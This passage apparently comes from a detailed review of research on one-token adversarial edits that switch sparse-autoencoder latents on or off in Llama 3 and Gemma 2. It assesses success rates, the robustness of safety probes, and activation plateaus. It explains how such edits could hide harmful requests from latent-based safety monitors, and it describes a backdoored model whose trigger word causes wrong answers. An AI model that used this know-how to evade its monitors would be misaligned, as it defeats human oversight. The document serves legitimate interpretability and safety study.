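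Li and colleagues therefore use two measures. They shortlist candidate tokens using the gradient of a smooth loss on the encoder's continuous output. They then choose the best candidate in each round by a discrete measure, which is overlap for a whole set of latents or rank for a single latent.

When the goal is the whole set of latents, the smooth loss is the *cosine similarity* of the two codes, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they share no active latents. It can't replace the overlap ratio because large values dominate it. Suppose $x_2$ has one latent at 10 and three others at 1. A candidate text with the same large latent at 10 and three unrelated latents at 1 has a cosine similarity of 0.97, though it shares only one of the four latents. A candidate with all four of the right latents at 1 gets 0.64.

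For one latent, the smooth loss is the *log-softmax* of its score. Softmax turns a list of scores into shares that add up to 1, with higher scores taking much larger shares, and the log-softmax is the logarithm of one latent's share:

$$\log \text{softmax}(a)_i = a_i - \ln \sum_j e^{a_j}$$

The search raises this number to switch a latent on and lowers it to switch a latent off. The number depends on all the scores, so it can improve without the latent getting closer to flipping. In the earlier example of four invented latents with scores 3.1, 1.2, 1.1 and −0.8 under TopK with K = 2, the search might aim to switch on the third.

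| | Score of latent 3 | Log-softmax | Rank | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 1.1 | −2.27 | 3 | off |
| Edit A lowers latent 1 from 3.1 to 2.1 | 1.1 | −1.60 | 3 | off |
| Edit B raises latent 3 by 0.5 | 1.6 | −1.83 | 2 | on |

By the log-softmax alone, edit A would win. By rank, edit B wins, and it is the one that flips the latent.

Selecting edits by the target latent's rank suits the TopK autoencoders of Llama 3 better than the JumpReLU autoencoders of Gemma 2, where a latent is active whenever it exceeds its own threshold. In Gemma, a search that selects by rank may choose an edit that lowers other latents over one that brings the target closer to its threshold. If so, the search would miss some flips that selecting by threshold would find.

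### How much of the vocabulary the search covers

For one latent, Li and colleagues run 10 rounds, each with a shortlist of 300 tokens and a batch of 100 candidates. That makes at most 1,000 trials per position, equal to about 0.8% of Llama 3's vocabulary or 0.4% of Gemma 2's. Repeats reduce the number of different tokens tried. If the draws are independent, 100 draws from a list of 300 give only about 85 different tokens, and the next round's list may contain many of the same ones.

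The 1,000 trials are better than random guesses because the gradient selected them. If one of them flips the latent, anyone can check this by running the model on the edited text. If the search finds no flip, one of the 99% of tokens it did not try might still work.

Thompson and colleagues report that two searches of this kind, greedy coordinate gradient and their own variant, often get stuck on a text that no single swap improves, although a better text exists elsewhere. They ran their variant 60 times on the same neuron with different random starting texts. The strongest activation it found ranged from 2.4 in the worst run to 10.2 in the best, even though each run tried up to 76,800 candidates. Their task was harder in one way, since all 12 tokens were open to change, but a researcher who had done only the worst run would have badly underestimated how strongly the neuron can activate.

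Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, tested the same algorithm on 205 autoencoder latents of Gemma 2 2B and a Llama model, and also on models with a deliberately planted hidden behavior. One of these models gave wrong answers to science questions whenever the word "flower" appeared in the prompt. The researchers knew the trigger and checked whether a search for prompts that cause wrong answers would find it. Greedy coordinate gradient found it in 2.5% of cases, and a version with a fluency penalty found it in 5.1%.

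That test is harder than the one Li and colleagues face, because the search had to work from the model's answers. The answers give little guidance until the right word is in place, while a latent's score usually responds at least a little to every token. For a different trigger, Graham and colleagues replaced the answers with a direction inside the model that was trained to detect the trigger, and the search brought out the hidden behaviour nearly 100% of the time. On the 205 latents, greedy coordinate gradient found texts with higher activations than the best known examples from a training corpus in about 69% of cases, counting only outputs about as predictable as human writing. So the algorithm is fairly good at moving latents, but it misses many flips.

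Li and colleagues acknowledge part of this. In the first version, they call the strength of the attacks "fundamentally bounded by compute constraints", since they ran all the experiments on a single 80 GB graphics processor, and they expect more rounds to do better. Searches for whole sets of latents already run more rounds in that version, 50 for a targeted suffix and 30 for a targeted replacement. A 50-round search takes about ten minutes on the longer texts.

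For a single position, one could skip the search and try every token in the vocabulary. This takes about 128,000 runs for Llama 3, and each run gives the scores of all the latents in the autoencoder. A search for five latents takes up to 5,000 runs, so trying every token takes about 26 times that maximum for Llama 3 and about 51 times for Gemma 2. Doing this at every position in 200 texts would take a lot of compute, but doing it on a small sample would show how many flips the search misses.

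### Nothing in the search protects the output

Li and colleagues define their goals in terms of latent codes and edit distance. Neither the smooth loss nor the rule that picks the winner includes the model's predictions, so a candidate that flips the latent and completely changes the model's output scores as well as one that flips the latent and changes nothing else.

Earlier work on image classifiers made the output part of the problem. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, constructed pairs of images that look the same to a person and get the same predicted label but very different explanations, such as maps of which pixels mattered. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, wrote the requirement into the loss. With $M$ for the explanation map, $M^t$ for the false map that they wanted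 to produce, and $y$ for the network's output, they minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \|M(x') - M^t\|^2 + \gamma \, \|y(x') - y(x)\|^2$$

The number $\gamma$ sets how heavily the attack penalizes a change in the output. In tests on 100 images for each explanation method, the predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001.

An attacker can change every pixel of an image by a tiny amount and so trade the two terms off smoothly, which isn't possible with whole tokens. But a token search could easily account for the output by keeping, of the candidates that flip the latent, the one whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the original predictions. Li and colleagues instead limit the edit to one token and check afterwards whether it affected the model.

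A targeted example from their first version shows why the missing term matters. The original sentence is about a scholar of Islamic architecture, and the target sentence is about the sensors and route planning of autonomous vehicles. The search found the three-token suffix "UAV AMC algorithms". A UAV is a drone, so the edited text mentions an unmanned vehicle and algorithms. Some of the latents it now shares with the target sentence therefore probably should be on.

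Some edits left the model's predictions unchanged even though the search did not optimize for this. A search with an output term could presumably find more such edits, or cleaner ones.

### Colgate and the mycelium

The published version gives an example with a harmless text, the headline "Colgate to cut workforce". Latent 86163 has the fourth-highest score on this headline, and the search tries to switch it off by replacing "to". It uses the gradient of the latent's log-softmax at the embedding of "to" to shortlist 300 tokens. In each round, it runs the model on up to 100 edited headlines and keeps the one that ranks latent 86163 lowest for the next round. The search ends with "Colgate mycelium cut workforce" (mycelium is the thread-like body of a fungus), where latent 86163 ranks 1,247th, well outside the small group of latents that are on.

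A latent that leaves the leading group can fall 1,243 places after a fairly small drop in its score, because an autoencoder has many thousands of latents whose scores lie close together below the leading few.

A person would still take the edited headline to be about job cuts at Colgate, with a stray word in it. But in headline English, "to cut" means the cuts are planned, and without "to" they may already have happened. Switching off latent 86163 is a mistake if it responds to layoffs, but at least partly correct if it responds to announcements of future plans, because the replacement removed the only word that marked the cuts as still to come.

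## How often one changed token works

The Colgate headline is an example of a single successful search. Li and colleagues ran such searches on hundreds of texts to find out how often they succeed. For a single latent, they report a success rate, the share of attempts in which the chosen latent flipped. For the whole set of active latents, they report the concept overlap ratio before and after the edit. The two versions of the study have different designs, so their figures can't be meaningfully pooled.

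| | First version (May 2025) | Published version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3 8B (layer 20, TopK) and Gemma 2 9B (layer 30, JumpReLU) | The same two, plus Gemma 2 2B |
| Latents per autoencoder | About 131,000 | About 16,000 to 131,000, in five model and autoencoder combinations |
| Texts | AG News, Art & Science | The same two, plus AdvBench and SST2 |
| Chosen latents per task | Ten | Five |
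| Edits | One replaced token or a suffix, as separate settings | Every token position in turn, plus a one-token suffix, averaged together |
| Runs | Three | Five |

Each test starts with a pair of texts on unrelated subjects, and the search edits the first one. AG News pairs business headlines with sports headlines, and Art & Science pairs generated sentences about the humanities with sentences about technology. SST2 pairs positive phrases from film reviews with negative ones. AdvBench is a list of harmful requests, which the researchers pair with harmless questions. AdvBench is the closest to the monitoring problem, because the edited text is one a safety system should catch.

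The published version uses 200 pairs for each combination of dataset and autoencoder. An Art & Science sentence has 20 to 30 tokens, so each latent takes 21 to 31 searches per pair, and a task with five latents takes 21,000 to 31,000 in total. An average over that many searches will be fairly steady, but the searches all use the same 200 pairs. The pairs also differ between models, because the researchers keep only pairs with a low starting overlap, which varies by model. A gap of a few points between Llama and Gemma is therefore weak evidence that one is more fragile than the other.

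### Where the researchers read the latents

In both versions, the researchers read the latents at the last word of the fixed phrase "The previous sentence is about", which follows every text. They reason that the residual stream holds information both about meaning and for predicting the next token, and that the phrase helps bring out the meaning.

When "mycelium" replaced "to", latent 86163 switched off at the word "about", seven words later. The model's attention layers had to carry the effect that far. Some of the latents active at "about" presumably respond to the added phrase and would be active after any text. That would help explain why two unrelated texts can share close to a third of their active latents before any edits.

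The success rates are also limited as evidence about monitoring, because the latents were read at a single word, "about". A monitor would more likely check a latent at every token of a prompt and raise an alarm if it turned on anywhere, so switching it off at "about" wouldn't be enough to prevent the alarm.

One part of the study reads latents at ordinary words. The researchers picked latents that have clear meanings on Neuronpedia, found a sentence that strongly activates each one, and searched for edits that switch the latent off at a word where it is strongly active. The latent for words like "hurled" was strongly active at "radio", "hurled" and "post" in its sentence, and a different edit switched it off at each word. Replacing "was" with "intelligence" worked for "radio", "Mesozoic" worked for "hurled", and changing "against a post" to "After a post" worked for "post". The model passes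 information only forward, so the last edit can't have affected the latent at "radio" or "hurled", which come before it, and a monitor that checked every word would still have flagged that sentence.

The second example, a long sentence about lard, sunflower oil and cholesterol, follows the same pattern, with a separate edit for each of three words. Li and colleagues call these attacks very successful and give examples without a success rate. How often a single edit could switch a latent off everywhere in a text is unknown.

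### Flipping one chosen latent

In the main experiments the researchers set four tasks for single latents, and the results differ enormously between them.

| Task | Which latents the search tries to flip | First version, Art & Science | Published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted activation | Off for the edited text, strongly on for the unrelated one | 56–63% | Over 60% |
| Targeted deactivation | Strongly on for the edited text, off for the unrelated one | 82–91% | About 90% |
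| Untargeted deactivation | Those with the highest values on the edited text | 23–34% | Lower than targeted |
| Untargeted activation | Those with the lowest values on the edited text | 0% | Fails consistently |

The published figures come from a summary whose main results are for Gemma 2 9B on AdvBench. The summary doesn't specify which tasks the 60% and 90% refer to, but they are probably the targeted ones, because the researchers report that untargeted attacks did worse on single latents.

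In one example of targeted deactivation, the input asks for instructions on "how to steal from a store without getting caught". Latent 36092 had the fifth-highest score on this text, but it dropped to 53,728th when "caught" was replaced with a percent sign and a closing bracket. In an example of targeted activation, the researchers paired the headline "Google shares bounce up 18 in trading debut" with one about a baseball team's search for a ballpark deal. Latent 2109 ranked third on the baseball headline and 9,715th on the Google one. Replacing "bounce" with "estate" in the Google headline raised it to ninth. The two headlines suggest that latent 2109 may respond to property deals, though the researchers don't say so. If it does, "estate" activated it for a legitimate reason, but the flip still counts as a success.

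Switching a latent off is easier than switching one on. A plausible reason is that, under the sparsity rules, an active latent can drop out in many ways, while an inactive one has to exceed thousands of others or its own threshold. It is therefore easier to hide something from a monitor that uses these latents than to trigger a false alarm.

Dead latents probably explain most of the zero in the bottom row. The choice of latents raises the rates in the targeted tasks, because every latent tested there can turn both on and off. Testing this group is reasonable, since a latent used as an alarm should be able to do both. But the 82–91% is not the chance of flipping a latent drawn at random from the 131,000. Li and colleagues conclude that any latent with a meaningful concept can probably be manipulated. Their targeted results support this for latents that are strongly active at the end of the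 added phrase on one of two short texts, but they extrapolate to other latents.

The published version also averages over positions, which makes its rates hard to translate into risk. Suppose a text has ten tokens, so that each latent gets eleven searches, and the average success rate is 60%. If every latent flips at about 60% of the positions, an attacker who can choose the position will always succeed. If 60% of the latents flip at every position and the rest never flip, the same attacker will succeed 60% of the time. Because the attacker needs only one position that works, the reported rate is a lower bound on that attacker's success rate with this search, and the true figure could be much higher.

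Neither is there a baseline with random tokens. The published version has a control with synonyms, in which no chosen latent flipped, but a synonym is a much milder change than "mycelium". A test that replaced a word with a randomly drawn token would show how much of the 90% is due to the search and how much to the plain fact that nonsense words disturb a sentence. (It would cost very little, since it needs no gradients.)

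Text length seems to matter little. One token is 10% to 20% of an AG News headline, which has 5 to 10 tokens, but only 3% to 5% of an Art & Science sentence. Yet Li and colleagues report in the published version that the trends are highly consistent across all four datasets, with small variations. If flips came mainly from destroying part of the text, they should be much more common in the headlines.

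### Changing the whole set of active latents

For whole sets of latents, the first version reports relative changes. In Llama 3 8B, on Art & Science, a targeted search with a suffix raised the overlap with the unrelated text by 74.5%, from 32.4% to 56.5%, which is a gain of 24 percentage points. If the unrelated text had 100 active latents, the edited text would have shared about 32 of them before the edit and about 56 after it.

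That suffix also had three tokens, so this figure isn't evidence about one-token edits. The first version allowed three-token suffixes only for targeted searches on whole sets of latents in Art & Science.

The untargeted figure for Llama is −89.1%. The original text has a 100% overlap with itself, so after the edit about 11% of the most active latents were the same. This effect is much larger than the targeted one, which makes sense because an untargeted search succeeds with any change, while a targeted search has to bring in particular latents.

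The published version reports that replacing or adding one token could nearly double the overlap with an unrelated text, and could reduce the overlap with the original to roughly 20–30%. The targeted result is the more impressive of the two because it needs only one token, while the first version used three. The untargeted result looks weaker than the first version's 11%, but the published figure is an average over all positions, including those where an edit does little.

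| Original text | Edit | Overlap before | Overlap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for a tutorial on insider trading | "commit" becomes "Ethereum" | 28.7% with a question about analog watches | 57.9% |
| "Federated sales decline in August" | "sales" becomes "defenses" | 27.1% with a sports headline | 61.3% |
| "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" | "Depot" becomes "UITableView" | 100% with itself | 23.8% |
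| A request for a threatening letter | "MyBatis" added at the end | 100% with itself | 20.2% |

The researchers chose which examples to print, so these are probably among the more successful ones. The second raises the same doubt as the Google headline, since "defenses" is common in sports reports. The two words added in the untargeted examples are programming names that have very little to do with the surrounding texts: UITableView, from Apple's toolkit for phone apps, and MyBatis, from a database tool.

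The edited insider-trading request had a 57.9% overlap with the question about watches. For comparison, a text shares only about 70% of its most active latents with a copy in which one word is replaced by a synonym. The edited request was therefore nearly as close to the question about watches as a text is to an ordinary rewording of itself. But the latents at the end of the added phrase include some that nearly every text would share, and these count toward the overlap in both comparisons. The average overlap between randomly paired, unfiltered texts would help interpret these figures. The study's own pairs can't be used for this because the researchers picked them for their low starting overlap.

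### Suffix or replacement

An attacker can add a token at the end, which keeps all the original words, or replace a token, which removes part of the text. The first version treats these as separate settings. Its comparison of them is uneven for the targeted search on whole sets of latents, because the suffix attack used more tokens and more rounds of search.

The published version still lists suffix and replacement as a separate dimension of its framework, but it averages them in the results. For a sentence of n tokens, the suffix is one of n + 1 searches, so at 25 tokens it contributes less than 4% of the average, and the published rates are almost entirely rates for replacement. The individual examples offer a little evidence that a one-token suffix can do as well. The suffix "MyBatis" left an overlap of 20.2%, and the three untargeted replacements printed beside it left between 17.6% and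 23.8%. In a sentence from a film review about grief, the suffix "uxley" moved a latent from rank 16 to rank 11,918, further than any of the three replacements in the same list. These are too few cases to show which method is better, but they do show that an attacker doesn't need to delete anything.

### Earlier and later layers

The main experiments use one middle-to-late layer for each model. To test whether the choice of layer matters, Li and colleagues repeated the searches on whole sets of latents at several depths, from layer 10 to layer 40 in the first version of the paper. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers and Llama 3 8B has 32, so only Gemma has the deepest of these. In the published version, which uses AdvBench for this test, the attacks worked at every depth, but the results of the two kinds of search changed in opposite directions with depth.

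Targeted searches reached a lower overlap in deeper layers. The starting overlap was also lower there, so the published version shows the values before and after the edit. A relative figure would be misleading. For example, a rise from 10% to 20% in a deep layer would be a relative gain of 100%, which looks better than Llama's 74.5% at layer 20 although the absolute gain would be less than half as large.

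Untargeted searches became more effective in deeper layers. Li and colleagues suggest that these layers hold more abstract and more widely spread representations, which a single token can easily disturb but can't easily steer toward a chosen set of latents. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test whether the trend comes from the language model, as they propose, or from the autoencoders, which were trained separately for each layer. Differences in how many latents each autoencoder keeps active, or in how many have activations near its cutoff, could produce part of the trend. They tested the effect of depth only on whole sets of latents, so they don't report how the 90% deactivation rate changes with depth.

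### Moving an edit to another model

An attacker without access to a model's weights could search for an edit on an open model and then use it against the closed one. Li and colleagues tested this by giving the edited texts from one model to the others and measuring the overlaps in those models. They could run this test only for whole sets of latents, because latent 86163 in one autoencoder doesn't correspond to latent 86163 in another.

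The edits still had an effect on the second model, but a weaker one. How much weaker is hard to judge, because the published version calls the loss notable in the main text and marginal in the chart's caption. The chart gives the overlap after the transferred edit and the difference from the original attack, but working out how much of the attack survives would also require the overlap in the second model before any edit. Untargeted attacks should be compared with an ordinary edit, since even a synonym removes about 30% of the overlap. A transferred edit that leaves 60% would change the latents only a little more than a harmless rewording.

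Llama and Gemma have different vocabularies, so a string that is one token in Llama may be several in Gemma. An edit that changes only one token in the model where the search found it may therefore change several in the model it is transferred to, which makes it a larger edit by the study's measure.

### Evidence from other groups

No independent group appears to have published a re-run of these searches by October 2026, though Li and colleagues have released their code and data. The only check on the rates so far is the agreement between the two versions, which come from the same team using much the same method.

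*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) measures how latents respond to ordinary changes in a prompt, without searching for effective tokens. Mei and Ma changed 1,000 English prompts in six ways. Two were local edits, to punctuation or to words, and four changed the context or the format, for instance by adding an irrelevant sentence. In all 27 autoencoders they tested, across eight language models, the changes in context and format moved the responsive latents more than the local edits did, roughly three times as much on average. They measured the size of the change, not the number of flips, but the result suggests that a small, unoptimised edit disturbs latents fairly weakly and that the search contributes a lot by finding unusual tokens.

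Huang and colleagues come closer to counting flips. They ran TopK autoencoders for GPT-2 on texts and their paraphrases and checked which latents stayed on. Rare latents, which are on for between 0.5% and 5% of activations, stayed on 65.0% of the time in the smallest autoencoder of their main comparison and 58.5% in the largest, which also kept more latents per token. Paraphrasing alone therefore switched them off 35% to 42% of the time. Latents that are on at least half the time nearly always stayed on (99.8% and 95.6%). These rates can't serve as the missing baseline, because a paraphrase changes many words where Li and colleagues change one. But they make a deactivation rate of 80% or 90% with a deliberate search more plausible.

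*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) found a similar weakness. It used language models to write new texts with the same properties as the passages that activate a latent, then checked whether the latent activated on them. Many latents with a clear meaning often stayed off, even though human judges confirmed that the new texts resembled the old ones. Across seven autoencoder variants, average sensitivity fell as the autoencoders got wider. A latent that misses many texts of the kind it normally responds to is unreliable for monitoring, even when nobody is trying to evade it.

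*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tested latents that seemed to represent reasoning. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, it took the 100 best candidates and inserted the tokens that most strongly activate each latent into text with no reasoning in it. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the latents became significantly more active. This test differs from a one-token search because it may insert several tokens and measures a rise in activation, which need not switch the latent on. But the result suggests why some activations in Li and colleagues' study succeeded. If a latent responds mostly to particular words, whatever the text is about, a search over the vocabulary only has to find one of those words.

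## Whether the model's predictions stay the same

A flipped latent is a problem only if the language model's predictions stay much the same. If "mycelium" changed the predictions as drastically as it changed latent 86163, the latent may have been responding correctly. The search ignores the output, so Li and colleagues checked afterwards whether the model still treated the text as being about the same thing. They used different tests in the first and published versions of their study, but neither compares next-token distributions, so nobody has directly tested the claim that the predictions barely change. Indirect evidence comes from experiments in which researchers alter a model's activations and observe the effect on its output.

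### Why a flip can leave the output alone

The latent and the prediction are both computed from $h$. The encoder compares a single score with a cutoff to decide whether the latent is active, while the prediction is computed by all the remaining layers, about twelve in the two main set-ups (layer 30 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B and layer 20 of 32 in Llama 3 8B). When the score falls from just above the cutoff to just below it, the latent drops to zero, but the $h$ that the later layers receive has changed only slightly.

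Those layers may also shrink small changes. Interference between overlapping features produces small stray readings, which would cause errors to build up from layer to layer if the network didn't suppress them. Suppose a neuron subtracts 0.5 from its input and outputs zero if the result is negative. A text edit that raises a stray reading from 0.1 to 0.2 leaves the output at zero, while a feature that is really present at 0.9 gives 0.4. Kaarel Hänni and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds in 2024 that networks computing with overlapping features need this kind of *error correction*.

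If they are right, the output should barely change as someone pushes an activation away from its starting point, then change quickly once the push is large enough. Researchers call the range where the output barely changes an *activation plateau*.

### Experiments on GPT-2 small

Stefan Heimersheim (2024) looked for plateaus in GPT-2 small. He took 10-token snippets of web text, recorded the residual stream at the last token just before the second layer, and rotated that vector in a random direction while keeping its length fixed. At each angle, he measured the KL divergence between the model's new predictions and its original ones. The divergence barely changed until about 40°. When he started instead from a random vector drawn with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the divergence rose immediately.

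A 40° rotation moves the tip of the vector by 2 sin 20°, or about 68%, of its length. In the invented examples of latents near their cutoff, a well-aimed push of 0.4% to 1% of the length flipped the latent. The comparison is loose because a random rotation is much less efficient than an aimed push at flipping a given latent, but the difference is large enough to suggest that latents can flip on a plateau. Heimersheim cautioned that the contrast with artificial vectors might only mean that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution".

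He also looked for *sensitive directions*, along which the output starts to change after a smaller push. As an easy substitute for feature directions, he pushed real activations towards other real activations, and the output changed after a smaller push than it did for random directions. His explanation was that two real activations differ in a limited number of features, so the push is concentrated in those features and overcomes the error correction earlier.

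This second result has not held up well. Daniel Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pointed out that the direction from activation A to activation B includes minus A, so a push along it also removes what was already there. This seems to disturb the output more than adding something new. When they instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, at layer 6 on about 2 million tokens, real and artificial directions had nearly the same effect. Heimersheim has since added a note to his report that he is less confident in the original finding.

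Lee and Heimersheim also moved $h$ along the decoder columns of autoencoder latents that were inactive on the given text. All of these columns changed the predictions more than directions drawn evenly from the whole space, but that is a weak baseline because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Columns from autoencoders with fewer active latents per token had larger effects than columns from the others, some of which changed the predictions less than the artificial directions that match this variation. Lee and Heimersheim acknowledge that the sparser autoencoders may have had larger effects only because their columns lie closer to the directions in which activations vary most. For GPT-2, then, the fact that an edit moved $h$ along a latent's direction is little evidence of whether the predictions changed.

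Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, asked whether activations assembled from latents behave like real ones. For each of 1,000 prompts, they took the activation just before the second layer, which typically has a length of about 56, and moved it towards one of four kinds of target in steps of 0.5, up to a total distance of 50. They recorded the step at which the final layer's activation changed fastest, which they preferred to KL divergence because they found that KL divergence tends to obscure the plateaus.

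| Target of the push | Mean step of fastest change | Length of push | Share of a typical activation's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 | 20.6 | 37% |
| Latents matched on how often they are on and on the angles between them | 43.5 | 21.7 | 39% |
| Latents matched only on how often they are on | 49.6 | 24.8 | 44% |
| Artificial random activation | 52.5 | 26.2 | 47% |

The spread within each row is 10 to 13 steps, so the four groups overlap heavily. All four directions also subtract the original activation, the problem that Lee and Heimersheim identified. A more useful test started at the assembled activations and pushed outwards. The plateaus around them were weaker than those around real activations, even when the researchers had matched the latents on both properties. At least in GPT-2 small, a plain list of active latents leaves out something about real activations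 that makes the output stable.

### Larger models

Plateaus do not seem to be peculiar to GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found regions where the output hardly responds to small changes of the activation, but is highly sensitive to them at the boundaries. Similar prompts tended to fall in the same region and to lead to similar next-token predictions. The regions became more sharply defined with more training and in larger models. The models ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, according to a workshop version, *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper*, which describes the experiments as preliminary.

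Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested six models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, including Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They rotated activations at layer 2 toward single directions and toward mixtures of two, and recorded the angle at which the activation near the end of the model had changed by a set amount. If the model corrects errors feature by feature, a mixture of two feature directions should need a larger rotation than either direction alone, because it lines up only partly with each.

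They summarise the result in an exponent $p$. If two directions are equally sensitive, an equal mixture of them needs a push

$$2^{\,1/2 - 1/p}$$

times as large as a push along either one, with the size of a push measured by the sine of the angle. For $p = 2$ the factor is 1, so mixtures are no different from pure directions. Random directions gave an average $p$ of 2.03. The decoder columns of 33 very active latents in Gemma 2 9B gave 2.28, which makes the factor about 1.04. The mixture needs a push only 4% larger. Directions that the researchers built from matched pairs of prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", gave 2.42, a factor of 1.06. In a toy network whose true features they knew, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4, or a factor of 1.12 to 1.15.

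This is better evidence than the GPT-2 results that the model treats autoencoder directions as somewhat special, but the effect is small and comes from a 16,000-latent autoencoder at layer 2, far from the layer 30 that Li and colleagues used in the same model. At least as relevant to one-token edits is a footnote reporting that the most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive ones, measured by KL divergence. Two edits that move $h$ equally far could therefore have very different effects on the predictions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also say that plateaus may come from general robustness that the model learned, rather than from the model correcting individual features.

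Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, show what happens at the edge of a plateau. They traced circles through activations of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B and measured how much a few layers spread apart or squeezed together neighbouring points. Real activations sat in basins, where the layers squeeze points together. Between two unrelated real activations was a ridge, where the layers spread points strongly apart. In the chat version of Llama 3 8B, refusals and ordinary answers fell into different basins. When the researchers moved the activation at the first token of the answer to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin, the model refused to answer.

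An edit that keeps $h$ within its basin should therefore barely change the output, while one that moves $h$ across a ridge could change it abruptly. But Finlayson and colleagues mapped basins for unrelated texts or broad contrasts such as English and Chinese. They expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations, such as those of the same token in slightly different contexts. A one-token edit produces such activations, here for the word "about" after two nearly identical sentences.

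Two other differences make these results hard to apply here. The plateau experiments change the activation at one token position, while an edit near the start of a sentence also changes the vectors at every later position. They also mostly change an early layer and measure the effect at the end of the model. If the early layers had fully smoothed out a one-token edit, $h$ would have been almost unchanged at layer 20 or 30, and an untargeted search could hardly have reduced the overlap with the original latents to 20–30%. A good part of the change must have survived that far, so if the predictions stay the same, the last dozen layers have to absorb it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, citing Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), *Activation plateaus*, say that plateaus are more pronounced the more layers lie between the change and the measurement. But Finlayson and colleagues saw basins across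 as few as four layers of Llama, so a dozen may be enough.

### Asking the model what the text is about

In the first version, Li and colleagues tested the output by having the language model continue the phrase "The previous sentence is about" after the original text and after the edited one, which gave two short summaries. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, then judged whether the two summaries had the same topic. They did in 93% to 100% of pairs, depending on the setting.

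In one failure that the paper prints, Gemma's summary of the edited text shifts to differential geometry, the mathematics of curved surfaces. Switching off may well have been the correct behavior for a latent in that case, because the model no longer treated the text as being about the same thing. The success rate still counts such flips. But these failures make up at most 7% of cases, far too few to explain the 82–91% success rate for switching off strongly active latents.

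To check the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, the researchers labelled 100 pairs of summaries by hand, and the judge agreed with 98 of the labels. This overall rate doesn't show how many of the few changed summaries the judge caught. If the hand-labelled pairs had the same mix as the rest, a judge that always answered "same topic" would have agreed with at least 93 of the labels.

Topic is also a coarse measure. A summary that changes from "planned job cuts at Colgate" to "job cuts at Colgate" keeps its topic but loses the information that the cuts are still to come. A judge that compares output text would also miss most probability shifts that don't change the top word, like edit B in the earlier cat example.

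The autoencoder reads only $h$, the vector at the word "about" in one layer. The model uses its whole network to write the summary, and its attention layers can draw on every earlier token, including the words the search left unchanged. It could therefore recover the topic from "Colgate" and "workforce" even if $h$ had changed a great deal. The summaries are good evidence that the model could still identify the text's general topic, but weak evidence that $h$ still contained the same information.

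The test does have an advantage over simply comparing next-token distributions. A summary is many tokens long, so the test may detect a change that appears only at the fourth or fifth word.

### Training a probe on the activations

The published version replaces the judge with *linear probes*. A linear probe is a classifier that takes the dot product of the activation with a learned vector, adds a bias, and classifies the concept as present if the result is positive. It works much like a single latent, except that researchers train it on labelled examples of the concept. Li and colleagues trained one probe for each combination of model and dataset, and each reached at least 90% accuracy on the original texts. They then sampled 600 edited texts per probe and measured how much more often the probe missed the concept in these than in the originals. The table gives this increase in percentage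 points.

| Model | Harmful request | Business news | Positive film review | Art or humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.3 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

Li and colleagues describe these differences as not significant. Most are tiny, but eight of the twelve are positive and none is negative, whereas pure noise would make some negative. The largest, 4.5 points, corresponds to 27 extra misses in 600 texts. Film reviews have the largest increase in all three models, probably because the verdict of a short review often depends on one word, and the searches replace every word in turn. Some of these extra misses may therefore be correct answers for the changed text.

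The probes address the main weakness of the summaries because they work on the activations themselves. The first column matters most for monitoring. After the edits, a simple classifier still recognised harmful requests nearly as often as before, so the activations still contained the information that a safety system needs.

A probe can't show that the activations as a whole stayed the same, though, because it depends on $h$ through a single number, and $h$ can move any distance perpendicular to the probe's vector without changing that number. Even along the vector, the score could drop from 8 to 0.5 and the answer would still be yes. Li and colleagues don't report the distance between the two activations, which would have been a more direct measure, although the search already computes both vectors.

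The figures also include only misses. A probe that was biased towards answering yes would miss very little on any text, edited or not. Ruling this out would require the false alarm rate on the unrelated texts, which the published version doesn't give. It's also unclear from the published version whether the 600 edits were ones that flipped their latent. If they came from all the searches, the sample includes failed edits, which may have changed the activation less.

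The search tried hundreds of tokens to flip a latent and none to flip a probe, so it doesn't show that probes are more robust than latents. A fair comparison would run the same search against the probe's score, and the probe might be just as easy to flip.

### From "outputs" to "activations"

The abstract's claim changed with the test, from nearly unaffected outputs to nearly unaffected activations, and both versions go beyond their evidence. The summaries show only that the topic of the model's text stayed the same, not the whole output. The evidence for stable activations is much weaker, because the probes tested only four yes-or-no properties.

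The newer wording is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. A latent can't flip unless $h$ changes, and the untargeted edits replaced most of the active latents. Li and colleagues explain that untargeted searches work better in deeper layers because "minor input perturbations can lead to disproportionate changes in model activations". Both this and the probe results could be true if the activations changed a lot in ways the probes don't detect, but then the abstract should not play down the effect on activations.

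The published version keeps the summaries as an informal check. The researchers read a number of them and report that the inserted tokens rarely appear, though the summaries sometimes differ, "perhaps due to randomness". Comparing next-token probabilities would have avoided this doubt, because the model computes them for a given text without any random draw. Of the paper's three wordings, the two tests best support the one in its conclusion, that the model "remains semantically stable".

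### What a direct measurement would involve

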